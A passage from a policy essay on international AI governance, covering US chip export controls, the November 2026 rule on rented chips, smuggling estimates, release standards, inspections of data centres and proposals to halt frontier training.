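| Detectability | High for public sales, low for private deals | Low | High for large sites, low for small ones |
| Shared interest | Limited to a few dangerous abilities | Weak | Weak while the controls target China |
| Substitutes | Rival models within months | Other open-weight models | Older or Chinese chips, more efficient methods |

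Published weights resemble encryption in almost every respect. Hosted models have few enough suppliers to make an agreement possible, but a ban on a hosted model is effective only until a competitor outside the agreement offers an equally capable one.

Computing power offers the best physical bottleneck for enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. They think building a secret factory for frontier AI chips is currently infeasible.

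The United States and China don't share an interest in controlling computing power. The Montreal Protocol bound the countries that wrote it, whereas the American chip controls are meant to hold China back. This gives China a strong reason to evade them and to build its own chip industry. The companies that run the existing chip factories might cooperate more with an agreement that limited both countries.

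### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. A rule meant to stop this took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule applies worldwide, including when a data centre takes on such customers after buying the chips.

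"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so each chip counts for 15,824 units and the limit is about 758 H100s.

The H200 is as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Ten H200s can hold a compressed copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a Chinese company could rent enough for 75 copies without crossing the limit. At 40% of full speed, those same chips would take almost eleven years to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The rule therefore restricts training frontier models much more than running them.

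A company could also spread its rentals over several data centres. The rule adds up the chips in centres that work together as one system, which makes it hard to split a large training run. But it doesn't seem to stop a company from serving customers from many small, separate sites.

To catch smuggling, the rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. A data centre in São Paulo with no Chinese customers now needs American permission for new advanced chips, while an American-owned competitor in the same city does not.

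The United States has loosened some of its controls and tightened others. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell H200s to China by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The November rule tightened control of rented chips, but it also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its category for model weights, which was the only general US control on weights.

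### Are the controls slowing Chinese laboratories?

Reports of delays appeared within a week of the rule. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources saying Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters. One source blamed this partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation and said the new rule could push the launch into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. It has already cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

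The only delay so far, at Z.ai, began before the chip rule took effect, so the safeguards against distillation are the likelier cause. The News International reports that Anthropic had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. The effects of the chip rule are still forecasts, and data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

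Moonshot's forecast would matter to people who depend on its models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the frontier when its weights came out, and the lag grows until the next release. If every Moonshot model were two months behind at release, the company's best model would be five months behind on average with releases every six months, and eight with yearly releases. Other Chinese laboratories could fill part of the gap, unless they had also lost their rented chips. A country that had turned to Chinese models because the United States cut it off would then be harmed by both American policies.

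Smuggling has weakened the controls from the start. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate was 660,000, roughly a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so the higher figures depend on assumptions about undetected smuggling. An earlier estimate by the think tank CNAS (2025) put smuggled chips at 1% to 40% of China's training capacity, with a median of 10%.

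Customs records support the idea that the trade is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Even so, the controls have left China with far fewer chips. If the equivalent of 660,000 H100s is a third of China's total, the country had about two million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that Broadcom shipped about that much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 alone, in the TPU chips it makes with Google.

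### Did the controls backfire?

The gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the restrictions pushed Chinese developers to build a cheaper, self-sufficient alternative and give it away. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents.

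The narrowing gap is weak evidence, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without controls. It also narrowed while the controls had large loopholes. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that regulators at first underestimated how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the American limits, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Because those chips were only slightly restricted, the models don't show what a good laboratory could do with very few chips.

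The patent study concerns chip companies rather than AI laboratories. Higher research spending also doesn't necessarily show progress, because a company that has lost its best supplier has to spend more just to stay where it was. Efficient methods make up for a shortage of chips only briefly, because an American laboratory can copy a published method and run it on more chips.

The argument is more convincing about open weights. A laboratory without enough chips to serve its customers has a good reason to publish its model and let other companies host it, as happened with Kimi K3. Chip controls may therefore delay the development of Chinese models but also make them spread more widely once they exist. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that the controls cannot stop a laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

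### When is a delay enough?

People often dismiss a control because someone can get around it. Whether that matters depends on what the control is for.

| Aim | What enforcement has to achieve |
|---|---|
| Keep residents' data away from a foreign company | Most people comply |
| Give defenders a head start | A delay longer than the repairs take |
| Keep a commercial or military lead | A delay that starts again with each new model |
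| Discourage distillation | Collecting the answers costs more than they are worth |
| Prevent an irreversible disaster | Nobody who could cause it gets through |

If a ban is meant to give defenders a head start, the length of the delay matters. Open-weight models have recently been four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. Mozilla was able to repair hundreds of flaws in Firefox in that time, but after almost seven months, the volunteers who maintain much open-source software had fixed only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Paying more people to fix flaws might help as much as a longer ban.

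Preventing a disaster is much harder than stopping most violators. Suppose twenty groups could each build a catastrophic system, and a treaty has an independent 95% chance of stopping each one. It would stop nineteen on average, an excellent result against ordinary crime, but the chance that it stops all twenty is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36%. To raise that to 90%, it would need a 99.5% chance of stopping each group. Reducing the number of groups that have enough chips may be easier than catching every group that does.

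### Common release standards

The United States and China could agree that no company may release a model, hosted or open-weight, until the model has passed certain tests. Any other country with a laboratory near the frontier would have to join before its models caught up. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives as an example a similar rule that developers must test how much a model helps people get weapons of mass destruction and deal with any serious risk before deploying it widely.

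Inspectors would have to check that the released model is the one that passed testing. This is simple with public weights, since anyone can download the file and compare its digital fingerprint with that of the tested version. But if the fingerprints don't match, the untested version is already public and can't be recalled. A company that hosts its model can withdraw a bad version, but it can also quietly replace the tested version or loosen the safeguards for a favoured customer.

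The standard would have to be narrow. Wassenaar's members defined hacking tools by what they do, which caused problems because the definition covered defenders too. The jailbreak scale that Anthropic is drafting with other companies may be a better model, because it measures how much help an attacker gets beyond what existing tools provide.

The agreement would probably fail over where to set the limit. An American negotiator might want it just below the best Chinese open-weight model, while a Chinese negotiator might want it just above. China also promotes open models as a matter of policy. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* reports that the chair's statement from China's World AI Conference in July 2026 endorsed international open-source ecosystems. A limit on a few hacking and weapons abilities has the best chance of being agreed, because China's own companies and power grids are also exposed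 to those abilities.

### Verified users

Providers could give everyone a model with strong safeguards, and vetted organisations a version with fewer, instead of sorting people by nationality. Anthropic already does this for security work. For this to work worldwide, the governments of supplier countries would have to accept each other's vetting, or at least promise not to overrule it, so that a hospital in Nairobi could apply once and rely on the decision.

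Someone would also have to check that providers vet their customers properly. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose that independent auditors review how well chip exporters investigate their customers. Auditors could do the same for companies that sell access to models, though no system for accrediting such auditors exists yet. Avellar and Grunewald rate their proposed audits as moderately effective, and warn that checks on customers work before a sale but don't show what happens afterwards. A vetted company could lend its account to someone else, or a government could vouch for its own spies.

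This approach suits a few thousand banks, hospitals and software companies much better than it suits hundreds of millions of consumers, because at that scale even a small error rate shuts out many innocent people. If the tiers applied only to hacking and similar abilities, most consumers would never need to prove who they are. The approach can delay attackers and make them pay more, but a determined intelligence service would probably get in.

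### Guaranteed access for allies

The United States could promise not to cut off friendly countries that protect the technology. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contained such a bargain. The eligible destinations included Canada, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, according to JD Supra. For some purchases, buyers had to certify that they would not transfer or rent out chips anywhere outside the eligible destinations. Under earlier chip controls, Japan and the Netherlands got exemptions as a reward for adopting matching rules, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.

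That reward made sense because the United States needed something from both countries, which make essential chip machinery. Spain, for example, was on the Diffusion Rule's list but has less to bargain with, and Kenya and Brazil were not on the list.

The bigger problem is that others might not believe the promise. The United States dropped the Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to comply, and a year later its order to Anthropic covered, in the words of *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), "any foreign person worldwide". A promise in a treaty or an act of Congress would be harder to withdraw than one in a regulation. The United States could also agree to give existing customers, say, six months' notice, except in emergencies. A government could still abuse that exception, but it would at least have to claim an emergency in public.

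Such a guarantee would mainly reduce the harm that enforcement does to people other than attackers, and give buyers a reason to help enforce the rules instead of evading them. The Montreal Protocol did something similar for poorer countries by giving them funding and extra time to comply. The guarantee would not, however, stop any attacker.

### Inspecting data centres

The American government can require inspections as a condition of selling chips, if the country with the data centre allows inspectors in. A treaty would also require the United States and China to open their data centres to each other or to a neutral body.

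The simplest check is to visit and count the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that governments could start doing this now, but that it takes too much labour to do continuously. Smugglers can also fool inspectors. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald describe the alleged scheme, in which fake servers with serial-number stickers stood in for the missing ones and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

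Other checks are cheaper. An exporter could ask a buyer to return a few randomly chosen chips at short notice, which would be difficult if the buyer had already resold them. A trusted server could also time how quickly a chip responds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within four milliseconds must be within 400 kilometres, since the signal has to travel both ways. An answer from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. However, the chip proves its identity with a secret key, and someone who extracted that key could fake the chip's location, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

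A chip's location does not show what it is being used for. Baker and colleagues describe six ways for governments to find out: security features in the chips, devices that tap the data passing between them, sensors that measure signals such as electricity use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. The methods that rely on people are nearly ready, but may fail if everyone involved is loyal. The technical methods will probably remain easy to evade until there is much more research.

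All of this research concerns operations that use thousands of chips for months. It could help enforce a limit on training or on serving a model to millions of people. It would do little to enforce a ban by nationality, because ten chips can run a leading open-weight model, and inspectors would have to look at users' private data to identify who was using a model.

### A halt to the most advanced training

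The most ambitious proposals would stop laboratories everywhere from building more capable systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods.

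People could keep using existing models. Everyone would miss the improvements that later models would have brought, so no country would fall behind by complying.

Other proposals set the limit as high as 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Enforcement depends heavily on which limit is chosen. The table shows how long a secret site would take to exceed each limit if its chips ran at 40% of full speed.

| H100s at the site | To reach 10<sup>24</sup> | To reach 10<sup>27</sup> |
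|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 10 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a data centre inspectors could find. One with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and can usually be identified on satellite images by its cooling towers. One with 1,000 has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit into a shipping container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if its owner tries to hide it. The satellite estimate rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

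Satellites could therefore help to enforce a limit of 10<sup>27</sup>, but not one of 10<sup>24</sup>, because a site too small to recognise in satellite images could exceed that in a month. To enforce the lower limit, inspectors would have to trace chips that companies have already sold. Epoch AI could link 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

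The higher limit would not stay safe forever, because better methods let developers build the same model with less computing power. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, a hypothetical rate, a model that takes 10<sup>27</sup> operations today would take about 10<sup>25</sup> after four years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well. Research is harder to check than chips, since a new training method may exist only in a few people's heads. A ban would also give violators a reason to split their training across many small sites.

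Both leading countries, the United States and China, would have to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries alone would gain perhaps a couple of years. They also admit that the political will for a treaty does not exist. This could change quickly. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as a sign that even rivals can cooperate fairly quickly when a threat is severe enough. But the technical checks would take years to develop, so governments that wait for a crisis would have to rely on inspectors, informers and spies. Governments could practice in the meantime by testing location checks on chips they already export to Malaysia or Singapore, where the United States wants better evidence anyway.
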